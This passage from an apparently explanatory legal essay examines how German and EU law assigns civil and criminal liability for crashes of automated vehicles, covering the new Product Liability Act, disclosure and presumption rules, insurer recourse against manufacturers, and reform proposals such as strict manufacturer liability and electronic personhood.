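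A company that develops driving software for a carmaker is therefore liable alongside the carmaker if the software makes the car defective. The same applies to the provider of a digital service that the car cannot do without. In an example from the German federal government, an autonomous vehicle crashes after its navigation service suddenly fails. The vehicle manufacturer and the service provider are both liable, provided the manufacturer agreed to the service being connected to the vehicle. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, as an American or Chinese robotaxi maker would be, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are also liable.

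The bill keeps the test for a defect but adds circumstances that courts must consider, including the effects of a product's ability to keep learning, foreseeable interaction with other products, and cybersecurity requirements.

The larger change is the date used to judge whether a product is defective. Under the old act, a court asks what people could expect when the manufacturer put the car on the market. Under section 8 of the bill, if the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, the court asks what people could expect when that control ends. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so a connected car will usually be judged by the standard at the time of the accident.

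The manufacturer also loses a defence for some defects. It can normally escape liability by showing that the product probably did not yet have the defect when it was sold, but not if the defect comes from software, a connected service or the lack of an update needed for safety. For example, a manufacturer that discovers in 2029 that its cars misread mirrored doors can no longer escape liability by arguing that they met the standard of 2027.

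This is in some tension with another rule in section 8, under which a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or a better update comes out later. Older cars do not become defective because a competitor's new software brakes slightly earlier in fog. But if the old software cannot cope with fog at all and a correction is available, the manufacturer can hardly describe the correction as an optional improvement. Courts will have to draw the line between these cases. They will also have to decide whether a manufacturer that shuts down its update servers after eight years has given up control or merely failed to use it.

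Owners can also contribute to the danger. According to the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update if it supplied the update and the owner did not install it. A pedestrian hit by the car would still have the claim against its keeper.

The new rules may also help the victim of a cyberattack, who could lose the claim against the keeper if the attack counted as force majeure. If the attacker exploited a security gap that made the vehicle defective, the attacker's role in causing the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

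### The trailer crash under the old law and the new

Suppose the company car reached the market in 2025. The employee's claim would proceed as follows under the old act:

1. The employee obtains the section 63a data from the employer, which is the keeper, and shows that the system was driving.
2. The employee has to prove a defect. An expert can examine the wreck and the crash site, but needs the sensor recordings and the software to explain why the car did not brake.
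3. The manufacturer denies a defect and suggests that the trailer was unlit or that another vehicle hid it until the last moment.
4. The judge may infer a defect from the fact that a car in clear weather hit a large, stationary object. If the manufacturer makes another explanation seem seriously possible, the inference fails and the employee is back at step 2.

If the same car reaches the market in 2027, the employee's position improves from the second step:

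1. The recorded data again shows that the system was driving.
2. The employee sues and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the data, photographs and the police report. The court then orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It could order the sensor recording, the test results for stationary trailers and reports of similar crashes.
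3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the car was defective.
4. If it does comply, the court still presumes a defect when the employee proves that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the injury in normal use. Both fit the trailer crash. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a Level 3 system to stop behind a stationary vehicle in its lane.
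5. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such a defect typically has such consequences. A broken leg is a typical consequence of a car that does not brake.

The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, for example if the sensor recording shows that a lorry ahead changed lanes and revealed the trailer too late for any car to stop.

Courts will have to decide what counts as an obvious malfunction. A car that hits a plainly visible trailer without braking should qualify, and so should one that drives into two people carrying a door. A car that hits a deer leaping out ten metres ahead should not, because it could not physically have avoided the collision. The shuttle that brakes hard for a plastic bag falls in between, because its brakes worked but its software wrongly treated the bag as a hazard.

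The bill also lowers the standard of proof in some cases without an obvious malfunction. A German judge must normally be convinced of a fact. But if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, the claimant only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. This suits machine learning well, because even an expert with the complete neural network may be unable to explain a particular decision. The bill does not define "likely" as a percentage, but the natural reading is "more likely than not".

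However, the employee can request disclosure only after filing the lawsuit, and in Germany the losing party pays both sides' costs. Someone with a modest injury and no legal expenses insurance may therefore never sue, and so never benefit from these rules. Appeal courts will have to publish their final product liability judgments, which may make it somewhat easier for later claimants to judge their chances.

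### A defect that nobody could have discovered

The manufacturer is not liable if the state of science and technology did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. The Directive lets member states exclude it, but the German bill keeps it.

The defence is narrow. The test is objective, so it does not matter what the manufacturer's own engineers knew. If a university had already published a study of how cameras misread mirrors, the manufacturer could not plead ignorance. Developers have also long known that image recognition makes strange mistakes, so after the airbag judgment of 2009 a manufacturer will seldom succeed by arguing that the network had never made a particular mistake before.

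The new rule on timing narrows the defence further. Under the old act, the court considered only what was discoverable when the car came onto the market. The bill moves that date to the end of the manufacturer's control. If a weakness came to light in 2028 and caused a crash in 2030, the defence fails even though nobody could have found it in 2027, when the car came onto the market. The defence remains available where the first accident of its kind reveals the problem. The victim of that accident may get no compensation from the manufacturer, which is hard to justify to someone in the employee's position, who cannot claim against the keeper either.

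### What the employee recovers

The new act covers injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health, and damage to property and private data. In this table, the employee had a private bicycle on the roof rack and a laptop, used mostly for work, in the back.

| Loss | Amount | Old act | New act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken leg, including lost earnings | €40,000 | €40,000 | €40,000 |
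| Private bicycle | €3,000 | €2,500 | €3,000 |
| Employee's own laptop, used mostly for work | €1,500 | €0 | €1,500 |
| Recovery of private photos on the laptop | €600 | €0 | €600 |
| Company car | €70,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Total | €115,100 | €42,500 | €45,100 |

Compensation for the bicycle rises by €500 because the new act abolishes the deductible for property damage. The laptop is now covered because the new act excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes, while the old one required mainly private use. Neither act covers the defective car itself. For that loss, the employer would have to rely on its contract with the seller. As a company, it has no claim under the Product Liability Act anyway, since both versions protect only natural persons in this respect.

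The old act also capped a manufacturer's liability for deaths and injuries at €85 million for each product or for identical products with the same defect. Germany's new act has no such cap. Most products were unlikely to cause enough harm to reach the old limit, but one faulty line of code can be in half a million cars. If it caused injuries with damages of €100 million, each victim could recover only 85 per cent of their damages under the old act and would have needed to prove fault under section 823 of the Civil Code to recover the rest.

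### Sold before the date, updated after it

The old act continues to apply to every product that came onto the market or into service before 9 December 2026. This cutoff applies to each individual car, not to the model. A car comes onto the market when its manufacturer first supplies it for distribution or use, so one that an independent dealer received in November 2026 falls under the old act even if the customer buys it in January 2027. Two identical cars can therefore be subject to different rules of proof. Because claims normally expire ten years after a product comes onto the market, German courts will be applying the old act to automated cars until about the end of 2036.

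Now suppose that a car reached the market in October 2026, its manufacturer sends it new driving software in March 2027, and a week later it hits a cyclist. The transitional rule does not say expressly which act applies, and the answer may depend on what went wrong:

- If the update itself contains the error, the cyclist has a good argument for the new act. Software is now a product in its own right, and this software came onto the market in 2027. Schwartz's view that each update puts the corrected functions on the market again points in the same direction. The manufacturer would reply that the update is only a part of an old car.
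- If the update changes the car substantially, for example by adding Level 3 driving that the original risk assessment did not foresee, the cyclist could argue that the whole car is a new product. The bill gives some support for this by restarting the ten-year period when someone makes a substantially modified product available. But its express rule on who becomes the manufacturer of a modified product concerns changes made without the original manufacturer's consent.
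- If the error was in the car from the start and the update merely failed to correct it, the old act probably applies. The cyclist would then rely on the manufacturer's duty under section 823 to monitor its products, without the new presumptions.

The cyclist's expert may have to work out which software version contained the error before the court can decide whether the manufacturer has to disclose the software. That is a poor result for rules meant to spare injured people this kind of proof. A court could avoid it by ordering disclosure whenever it is plausible that the update caused the injury.

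### The argument over disclosure

The Bundestag's legal affairs committee held a hearing on the bill on 13 April 2026. It invited Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK), the consumer representative Felix Methmann, and the law professors Gerhard Wagner of Berlin, Christiane Wendehorst and Martin Schmidt-Kessel. Their written statements fill 73 pages in Kulaga, Methmann and colleagues (2026), *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026*.

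In Kulaga's statement, the DIHK criticized the bill's rules of evidence most heavily. It argued that court-ordered disclosure contradicts basic principles of German civil procedure and resembles American discovery. It wanted claimants to describe the documents they seek as precisely as section 142 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires. It also warned that competitors could use an injured person's lawsuit to obtain trade secrets. Under the bill, a court can restrict access to secret material, but at least one person from each party and its lawyers may see it. The DIHK preferred to let only the court or a neutral third party bound to secrecy see it.

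The Bundesregierung justified disclosure on the ground that claimants lack information about how complex products are made and how they work. This is convincing for driving software, because a claimant who could name the right log file would already know much of what the lawsuit is meant to establish. Requiring the precision that the DIHK wanted would therefore defeat the purpose of disclosure. The DIHK's fear that competitors would pose as claimants also seems exaggerated for car crashes, since a claim has to arise from an actual injury or actual damage to a person's property or data. Trade secrets deserve protection, but if only the judge could see the software, nobody on the claimant's side could challenge the manufacturer's explanation of it. An independent expert who reports on the relevant part of the code would often be enough for both sides.

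The DIHK's stronger objection concerned test records. It feared that courts would hold failed tests against a manufacturer unless the company had also documented what it changed afterwards. A careful developer of automated driving deliberately causes thousands of failures in simulation, and a court that treated each one as an admission would penalise it for testing thoroughly. But the developer of a Level 4 vehicle already has to document its safety assessment for approval, so the additional work should be smaller than for a maker of kitchen appliances. The government estimated the direct cost of disclosure at about €26,000 a year for all companies combined, which seems very low if even one lawsuit over driving software goes ahead.

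The carmakers' interests were raised mainly by broader associations. The Federation of German Industries (BDI), to which the carmakers' association VDA belongs, objected that the reform shifts a balanced system against industry and invites abusive lawsuits. BDI (2026) called for a narrow interpretation of the new rules and better protection of trade secrets. In its *Stellungnahme des Gesamtverbandes der Deutschen Versicherungswirtschaft*, the insurers' association GDV asked the legislature to limit disclosure to what EU law strictly requires. Insurers have interests on both sides, since they cover manufacturers but can also use the new rules to seek recourse for what they have paid to victims.

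Most of these objections came too late to change the principle, because the Directive itself requires disclosure and the presumptions. The Bundesrat (2026) noted in January that the bill increases the burden on manufacturers, especially component makers, but considered this largely unavoidable for the same reason.

### The directive that never came

The European Commission had also planned an AI Liability Directive, which it proposed on 28 September 2022 together with the new Product Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive was meant for fault-based claims, which are claims under national law against anyone who was careless in developing or using an AI system.

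The proposal would have kept the fault requirement but made claims easier to prove in two ways. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. They would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output if the claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output.

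In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and it later did so. Critics had considered the directive premature or unnecessary given the new product liability rules. The Commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, also argued that it would not have produced uniform law, because each member state would have implemented it differently.

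Axel Voss, who was in charge of the proposal in the European Parliament, objected that companies and victims would now face a patchwork of national laws. Supporters of the proposal point to harm that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination by recruitment software or purely financial loss, and to careless users of AI who did not manufacture it.

Losing the proposal matters less for road accidents in Germany, because most claims go no further than the vehicle's keeper. The proposal would also have been of limited use against carmakers, because most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly to vehicles covered by type-approval law. Claimants could therefore not simply have pointed to a breach of those duties.

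It could have helped a courier company whose parked van is destroyed by a shuttle that a hacker has hijacked. If a court accepts the attack as force majeure, the shuttle's keeper does not have to pay. The new Product Liability Act does not cover the loss, because the company is not a natural person and used the van only for work. The company then has to prove under section 823 that the manufacturer neglected the shuttle's security, without the new disclosure rules or a presumption that the neglect let the hacker in.

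## Who bears the cost in the end, and should the manufacturer take the keeper's place?

Once the keeper's insurer has compensated the victim, it can try to recover the money from whoever caused the accident, which lawyers call recourse (Regress). If a defect in the driving system caused the crash, the insurer turns to the manufacturer, which usually has its own liability insurer. In 2017 the German legislature left it to the two insurers to settle who finally pays, according to the official reasoning quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

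### How the claim passes to the insurer

If a defective vehicle injures someone, the keeper and the manufacturer both owe the victim compensation. They are joint debtors, so the victim can demand the whole sum from either but receives it only once. Under section 426 of the Civil Code, a joint debtor who has paid can demand the other's share, and takes over the victim's claim to that extent. If the keeper's insurer has paid, the keeper's claim passes to the insurer under section 86 of the Insurance Contract Act (VVG). The keeper must preserve this claim and help the insurer enforce it, for example by handing over the vehicle's data.

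Section 426 divides a debt equally unless there is a reason not to. After an accident, courts look at how much each side contributed to it. Schwartz expects the manufacturer to bear all or nearly all of the loss if a defect caused the crash, and the keeper to bear a share only if they were at fault themselves, such as by missing an inspection.

Some authors have considered deducting something for the vehicle's operational risk as well. A 20 per cent deduction would let the insurer recover at most €80 of every €100 it had paid. Schwartz opposes this because a defect normally shapes the accident so strongly that the general danger of having a vehicle on the road adds nothing. This argument is persuasive for a shuttle that fails to detect a cyclist in plain view.

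### A broken hip and €46,000

A transport company runs a driverless shuttle that it bought from a manufacturer. The shuttle turns right, fails to detect a cyclist riding straight ahead beside it, and breaks the cyclist's hip. Treatment costs €22,000 and the cyclist loses €8,000 in earnings. Compensation for pain and suffering comes to €15,000, and the bicycle was worth €1,000.

1. The cyclist writes to the transport company's motor insurer and receives €24,000.
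2. The cyclist's health insurer has already paid for the treatment, so it collects the other €22,000 from the motor insurer.
3. The motor insurer now holds the transport company's claim and demands €46,000 from the manufacturer.
4. The manufacturer's insurer replies that a parked van hid the cyclist until the last moment. It offers €10,000 to close the file.
5. The motor insurer can accept and bear the remaining €36,000, or it can sue.

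The loser of a lawsuit pays the court, the experts and both sides' lawyers. Statutory scales tie the court's and lawyers' fees to the sum in dispute, but an expert analysing driving software charges about the same whether the shuttle broke a hip or dented a bumper. The insurer gains the amount of the claim if it wins and pays all the costs if it loses, so suing is worthwhile only if its chance of winning exceeds the costs divided by the sum of the costs and the claim.

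| Claim | Court and lawyers, first instance (approximate) | Expert | Chance of winning needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dented bumper, €4,000 | €2,200 | €30,000 | 89% |
| Broken hip, €46,000 | €10,000 | €30,000 | 47% |
| Severe brain injury, €2 million | €85,000 | €30,000 | 5% |

By suing, the insurer would give up the guaranteed €10,000 from the offer, so it needs an even higher chance of winning to make a lawsuit worthwhile, about 58 per cent in the cyclist's case. A manufacturer can therefore settle many medium-sized claims cheaply, and claims for damaged bumpers will rarely reach it at all.

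Large insurers can avoid this problem by combining claims. If the same error has dented twenty bumpers, an insurer that covered all twenty vehicles can bring one lawsuit over €80,000 with one expert, and the chance of success it needs falls to about 34 per cent. Insurers and manufacturers could also agree in advance to split claims by fixed percentages. German liability and health insurers already settle many claims this way, without examining the individual case.

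Proof is the other obstacle. In May 2026 the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages reported that recourse against manufacturers is often slow and often fails, because the systems are complex and claimants have limited access to their data. The new product liability law should help, since the EU directive behind it lets those who have taken over an injured person's claim use its rules on disclosure and presumed defects. But these rules do not cover vehicles that reached the market before 9 December 2026, or damage to a company's property. If the shuttle had hit a courier's van, the insurer would have to claim under section 823 of the Civil Code and prove the defect without these rules. The manufacturer would then have to show that it was not at fault.

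Recourse matters less when the same group builds and operates the vehicle. MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary, pays the insurance premium for its vans in Hamburg, and Volkswagen would face the recourse claim if one of them injured someone. The dispute over who should pay mainly concerns private cars and operators, such as transport companies, that buy their vehicles from an outside manufacturer.

### What the insurers want

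HUK-Coburg, Germany's largest motor insurer, covers 14 million vehicles, about one in five. Its position paper *Autonomes Fahren* (HUK-Coburg, 2025) describes recourse as a service to victims, in which the insurer compensates them promptly, checks whether the vehicle was at fault and approaches the manufacturer without involving the victims. HUK-Coburg opposes making manufacturers mainly responsible outside the compulsory insurance system, because it believes this would complicate a system that works and put victims' protection at serious risk.

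Martin Stadler, head of insurance law at Allianz's German motor and property insurer, took the same position at a traffic law conference in Goslar in January 2023. Stadler also chaired a working group of the insurers' association GDV on policy terms and questions of principle. According to the summary in the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag's *KI-Haftung im Straßenverkehr/ Haftung beim autonomen Fahren*, Stadler argued that the European Commission's liability proposals offered accident victims nothing that keeper liability did not already give them. Stadler contrasted a child badly injured by a computer-driven car, who needs a claim that is easy to enforce, with someone whose job application an AI system has rejected.

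These companies have a stake in the answer, because motor insurers would lose business if manufacturers insured their own cars' accidents. They are right that victims have an easy claim today, but their praise for the present system is little evidence that the right party bears the cost in the end.

There is little evidence on this point. HUK-Coburg's paper gives no figures on how often the insurer takes recourse or how much it recovers, and neither does the Bundestag's research service. Past experience is also a poor guide, because motor insurers have had few occasions to pursue carmakers and automation will give them many more. Technical failures accounted for only about 1 per cent of accidents in 2021, according to official statistics cited by Schwartz.

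HUK-Coburg's main demand is a statutory right to vehicle data on equal terms. Under the EU's Data Act the right belongs to the user, so an insurer needs the user's cooperation. In November 2025 the company complained that Germany still had no law to implement the Act. It also wants the data for new tariffs and services, which partly explains the demand. But an insurer that cannot see what the sensors recorded has little chance of showing that the software failed, so the demand is justified at least for accidents.

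### The economic argument

Schwartz, following Gerhard Wagner, points out that the keeper pays for accidents whichever company bears the liability, because motor insurers pass the expense on through higher premiums and manufacturers through the price of the car. Moving liability from one to the other therefore does little to make the burden fairer, but it can change who has a reason to prevent accidents.

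Economists of law would place the cost on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the damage at the lowest expense. For errors in driving software, this is clearly the manufacturer, because the keeper can choose not to use the car but cannot improve its ability to recognise cyclists, for example.

Consider a manufacturer with 100,000 cars on the road. For €8 million it could develop an update that would prevent €12 million worth of accidents. Society gains €4 million, so the manufacturer should do it. Whether it has a financial reason to do so depends on how much of the damage it would otherwise have to pay:

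- If insurers recover everything from it, the update saves it €12 million and is worth developing.
- If they recover half, the update saves it only €6 million and loses it €2 million.
- The point at which the update pays for itself is a recovery rate of two thirds.

Failed recourse is thus more than a private loss for an insurer. It can keep a worthwhile safety improvement off the road.

Defenders of the present system can reply that prices give the manufacturer the same incentive. The update avoids €120 of damage per car. If insurers charge that much less for the safer model over its lifetime, buyers should be willing to pay more for it, and the manufacturer earns its €8 million back through sales. German insurers already sort car models into classes by claims record, so they have a way to charge less for safer models.

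It works slowly, though, because the classes reflect several years of claims. They also do not separate accidents under automation from those with a person at the wheel. Even with better statistics, the manufacturer could not charge the 100,000 owners more when an update lowers their premiums, because they have already paid for their cars. It could do so only if they paid a subscription for the driving function. Liability and concern for the brand's reputation are therefore more reliable incentives for cars already on the road.

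A few authors want to reduce the manufacturer's liability instead. Some fear that strict rules discourage innovation, and one expected the threat to a company's reputation to keep it careful. Schwartz replies that a damaged reputation does not compensate anyone. Lennart Lutz argues that the keeper should bear the cost because the keeper decides how much the car drives. Schwartz answers that accidents have specific causes and do not simply accumulate with mileage. Both are partly right, since software causes a car to overlook cyclists, but the car will meet twice as many of them if it drives twice as far. A good rule would give the manufacturer a reason to improve the software and the keeper a reason to avoid pointless trips.

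### Keeping the keeper, at least for now

Diestel sees no need for reform, because victims are well protected and the dispute between keeper and manufacturer moves to the recourse stage, where professional insurers face each other. In Diestel's view, this largely evens out the difficulties of enforcing a claim, and the loss ends up divided as the law intends. Diestel also recommends combining keeper liability, compulsory insurance and recourse as a model for autonomous systems outside road traffic.

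The argument holds for bargaining power, because a motor insurer has lawyers and can wait, but not for information, because the insurer has no more access to the manufacturer's software than the cyclist does. Diestel's conclusion depends on recourse working in practice, but the research service's account suggests that it often does not.

A working group of the German states' justice ministries also concluded that autonomous systems in general need no new strict liability for manufacturers and operators. Eva Lux of the North Rhine-Westphalian justice ministry, who presented the group's results in Goslar, thought some areas still needed improvement. For example, she saw a need to include the technical supervisor in the StVG's liability system, since the supervisor is currently liable only under the Civil Code.

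Wagner defended the present system only for a transitional period, although Diestel, at the same conference, counts Wagner among its defenders. Wagner argues that liability should follow control, and because digitalisation concentrates control with the manufacturer even after the sale, strict manufacturer liability should replace keeper liability in the long run. Until then, Wagner would keep the keeper's insurer because it gives victims one familiar place to claim. Wagner considers it essential that insurers actually take recourse against manufacturers, who otherwise have no effective incentive to build safer vehicles.

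The transition to automated cars could be long. HUK-Coburg cites a McKinsey forecast that in 2035 about 60 per cent of cars registered in Germany will still have no driver assistance or only very simple systems. Replacing the keeper with the manufacturer for automated cars alone would give victims two liability regimes to choose between, and with a Level 3 car they would first have to find out whether a person or the automated system was driving.

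Wagner's long-term solution would also need compulsory insurance for manufacturers and a direct claim for victims against the insurer, both of which keeper liability already has. A car built in 2030 may still be on the road in 2045, when its manufacturer may have gone bankrupt or left the European market. The manufacturer would also have to collect the money in advance. If accidents under automation cost an average of €150 per car per year, fifteen years of them would add €2,250 to the purchase price, ignoring interest, while the annual premium would fall by €150. A pensioner who only drives to the shops would pay as much as a commuter who covers 40,000 kilometres a year. A charge per kilometre would avoid this and preserve the keeper's reason not to drive needlessly.

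### Making the manufacturer strictly liable as well

Other authors would hold the manufacturer liable alongside the keeper. Georg Borges called for strict manufacturer liability in 2016. Diestel places this proposal in road traffic law, while Schwartz treats it as a reform of product liability. Martin Ebers worried that a manufacturer might escape product liability altogether by arguing that unpredictable behaviour is a necessary property of a learning system, not a defect.

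Schwartz does not share that worry, arguing that cars whose software keeps changing by itself on the road are not expected, and that a manufacturer that knowingly uses an unpredictable technology must secure it against dangerous behaviour. The gap Ebers describes has narrowed further now that software counts as a product and courts must consider its ability to learn.

The most detailed proposal comes from a 2019 book by Hey, which Schwartz quotes. A new section 7a StVG would make the manufacturer of an autonomous vehicle liable whenever its operation kills or injures someone or damages property, except in cases of force majeure. The keeper would remain liable too, and the two would divide the loss according to their contributions, as the keepers of two colliding vehicles do under section 17. Hey argues that the manufacturer should be liable because it creates a new danger, the vehicle's autonomy,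 for which product liability provides too little compensation.

In the cyclist's case, the motor insurer would no longer have to prove a defect, only that the shuttle was driving itself. It could then argue about how much of the cost the manufacturer should bear. If a court assigned 80 per cent to the manufacturer, the insurer would recover €36,800 of its €46,000. The rule would also help owners injured by their own driverless car, since they could normally claim from the manufacturer without proving a defect.

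Schwartz has three objections. The strongest is that the manufacturer would have to pay even when its vehicle did everything right, for instance when a small child runs into the road and no car could have stopped. Schwartz thinks this general risk belongs to the keeper, who benefits from the trip. Under Section 17, a court might assign most of such a loss to the keeper, but the manufacturer could still have to pay the victim first.

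Schwartz also claims, mistakenly, that a manufacturer which cannot escape liability has no reason to aim for especially high safety. A manufacturer that pays for every accident saves money with every accident it prevents, including those that no court would have blamed on a defect. Strict liability therefore gives it a stronger incentive than product liability, under which it gains little from being safer than the law demands.

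The last objection is that the Product Liability Directive rules out stricter national liability for defective products, and Hey concedes that this is a problem. The German legislature could answer that section 7a would attach liability to the vehicle's operation, whether or not the vehicle was defective, and that the Directive does not affect national liability on other grounds. The European Court of Justice might see this as a way round the Directive, so manufacturers would probably spend years litigating the question.

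The lawyer Paul Schrader proposed a more modest variant, which would treat the manufacturer as the vehicle's driver under section 18 StVG. The law would presume the manufacturer to be at fault unless it showed that nobody could have foreseen the error. Schwartz concludes that this would add almost nothing to existing claims.

### Operator liability and the 2019 Expert Group report

Sabine Gless and Ruth Janal proposed a separate operator liability in 2016, alongside keeper liability and product liability. An operator rule makes sense where several companies share the running of a vehicle. For example, a transport company may decide where a shuttle goes while the manufacturer supplies the maps, updates and control centre. The term "keeper" describes only the transport company's role.

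The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which advised the European Commission, developed this idea in its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. It recommended strict liability for technologies that operate in public spaces and can typically cause significant harm. The liable person should be whoever controls the risk and benefits from the operation. The group distinguished two kinds of operator:

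- The frontend operator is the person who mainly decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it. For a family car, this is roughly the keeper.
- The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support. For a car that receives regular updates, this will usually be the manufacturer or its software company.

If both exist, the one with more control over the risk should be strictly liable. The more a car drives itself, the more likely this is to be the backend operator. The group therefore comes close to Wagner's long-term position, but for different reasons.

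For deciding whom a victim can claim against, however, the "more control" test invites the dispute that keeper liability avoids. The cyclist cannot know who runs the shuttle's updates, and each company has a reason to say the other had more control. The test would work better for dividing the cost between the companies after someone has paid the victim. A statute could also name the liable operator for each type of vehicle in advance, although the German StVG has in effect done so by naming the keeper.

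In October 2020 the European Parliament recommended strict liability for the operators of AI systems. The Commission dropped the idea and reformed product liability instead, which Wagner welcomed. The Expert Group had also wanted stricter product liability, including for defects that arise after the sale while the manufacturer still controls the updates. The new Product Liability Act adopts much of what the group wanted.

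### Insurance without a liable party

Under several proposals, a common fund would pay the victim, so nobody would need to establish who was responsible. Janal has discussed an accident insurance scheme financed by keepers, manufacturers and possibly the state. Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann suggests that every party involved should be liable to the victim in full. The parties would then share the cost by criteria that can include a manufacturer's market share, and private individuals might pay nothing.

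Victims would do well under either model. Schwartz rejects both because manufacturers could pass the cost of the damage they cause on to the collective. How serious this problem is depends on how the scheme sets contributions. Suppose automated cars cause €100 million of damage in a year, and a manufacturer with 40 per cent of the market causes €10 million of it. If contributions are based on market share, it pays €40 million. If it then halves its own damage, the total falls by €5 million, but the manufacturer saves only €2 million and its competitors save the other €3 million.

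Contributions could instead depend on each manufacturer's accident record. Germany's statutory accident insurance for workers already uses surcharges and discounts to reward employers with fewer accidents. Such a scheme would meet most of Schwartz's objection, but it would have to either establish which accidents the software caused, which brings back the problem of proof, or charge manufacturers for all accidents under automation, which comes close to strict liability. Britain's law is similar but less radical, since the insurer pays first and keeps recourse against the manufacturer.

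Lutz has suggested a smaller change, under which the manufacturer would pay the premiums for the keeper's liability insurance. The victim would notice no difference. A manufacturer that paid premiums for its whole fleet would also be well placed to negotiate a lower price in return for giving the insurer data.

### The car as its own debtor

The most unusual proposal would make the vehicle itself liable as an "electronic person". In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots should have this status and be responsible for the damage they cause. AI experts and manufacturers objected in an open letter.

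Legal scholars have worked out several versions of the electronic person. It could be a third kind of legal person beside humans and companies, able to own property and sign contracts. A narrower model, the "Roboter mit beschränkter Haftung" (robot with limited liability), is based on the German limited company, the GmbH. In each version, the vehicle would need assets from which to pay. Keepers and manufacturers could finance a fund, provide starting capital or buy insurance. A public register would list each vehicle with its contact person and the amount available.

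If the vehicle itself were liable, an injured person could claim from it without proving a defect or identifying the responsible company. In Germany, injured people can already claim this way from the keeper's insurer. The idea is more interesting for countries and technologies without strict liability and compulsory insurance.

Making the vehicle itself liable would not make it drive more carefully. Only the people who write its software can respond to the threat of liability, and they would already have paid their contribution to the vehicle's fund. If the fund has a limit, the victims bear whatever exceeds it. With €10 million behind each vehicle, two accidents costing €7 million each would leave €4 million unpaid, unless someone had topped up the fund in between. The 2019 Expert Group considered legal personality unnecessary because existing persons and companies can and should answer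 for the harm. Schwartz takes the same view, which is also the majority view in the German literature.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Is the victim paid quickly? | Who has reason to make the software safer? | Who can insure the risk? | Effect on prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeper liability with recourse | Yes, by the keeper's insurer | The manufacturer, as far as recourse succeeds | Motor insurers, with the manufacturer's insurer behind them | Premiums carry whatever insurers fail to recover |
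| Keeper and manufacturer both strictly liable (Hey) | Yes, by either | The manufacturer, for its share of every accident | Both, but the manufacturer needs more cover | Dearer cars, lower premiums |
| Manufacturer replaces keeper (Wagner, long term) | Only with compulsory insurance for manufacturers | The manufacturer, fully | The manufacturer's insurer, which may face one error in a whole fleet | Much dearer cars or a charge per kilometre |
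| Operator liability (Gless and Janal, Expert Group) | Yes, if the law names the operator clearly | The operator, and the manufacturer if it is the operator | Whoever the law names | Depends on who that is |
| No-fault insurance | Yes | Manufacturers, if contributions follow their accident records | The common scheme | Contributions raise car prices, premiums or taxes |
| Electronic person | Yes, up to the fund's limit | Hardly anyone | A fund or compulsory insurer | Similar, but victims bear any excess |

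The German debate has given insurability too little attention. A motor insurer covers many makes and models, so one faulty update affects only part of its business. The manufacturer's insurer may have to pay for the same error in hundreds of thousands of cars at once. It owes the same amount if the motor insurers succeed in recourse, but they will have already compensated the victims and can wait for their money. This is a good reason to keep motor insurers as the first to pay, even if one wants the manufacturer to bear the whole cost in the end.

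None of the proposals reliably makes cars and insurance cheaper overall. The total falls when accidents become fewer and cheaper. In GDV (2017), the insurers' association forecast that driver assistance and automation would reduce motor liability claims by 9 to 20 per cent between 2015 and 2035. Measured against the roughly €14 billion in claims in 2015, that is €1.3 to €2.8 billion a year. The forecast already allowed for more expensive repairs, which offset part of the savings. Autohaus' *Assistenzsysteme und Versicherungen* reports on a newer study predicting that automation will keep raising repair costs. These savings depend far more on how safe the cars are than on which insurer pays, so the case for reform depends on incentives to make cars safer.

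On that test, the present system is good enough to keep only if recourse improves. The new rules of proof should be given time to see whether they achieve this. If they do not, the legislature could leave the victim's claim unchanged and reform only the recourse. For every accident while the system was driving, the keeper's insurer could recover a fixed share from the manufacturer without proving a defect, and the full amount if it proved one. Manufacturers would then pay something even for minor damage, and keepers would still pay for part of the risk of each trip. EU law might prevent such a reform, as it might Hey's section 7a, but insurers and manufacturers could agree on fixed shares voluntarily.

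To choose the share sensibly, both sides would need to know how often insurers claim against manufacturers, for how much, and how often they succeed. The GDV already compiles claims statistics for individual car models. It could add these figures and show accidents under automation separately.

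## Can anyone be punished when an automated vehicle kills?

Insurers and manufacturers can split the cost of a fatal accident even if nobody did anything wrong, but a German criminal court can convict only a human being who was personally at fault. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) traces this principle to the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. Criminal law therefore lacks the strict liability and the presumption of driver fault that make compensation easy. The prosecution must prove fault beyond reasonable doubt.

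German prosecutors also cannot charge the manufacturer as a company. Nor can they charge the car, a possibility that Gless and colleagues examine. A driving system has no conscience to respond to blame and no property to take as a fine. Scrapping the car would mean nothing to it, though a bystander might see it as an execution.

### What the prosecution has to prove

Section 222 of the Criminal Code (Strafgesetzbuch, StGB) punishes anyone who negligently causes a death with up to five years in prison or a fine. Section 229 covers negligent bodily injury, with a maximum of three years. Negligent damage to property is not an offence, as Universität Würzburg's *Strafrechtliche Produktverantwortung für Softwarefehler bei autonomen Systemen* (2019) points out, so a dented bumper remains a matter for the insurers. Both offences have the same elements:

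- Breach of duty: the accused took less care than a conscientious person in the same role would have taken.
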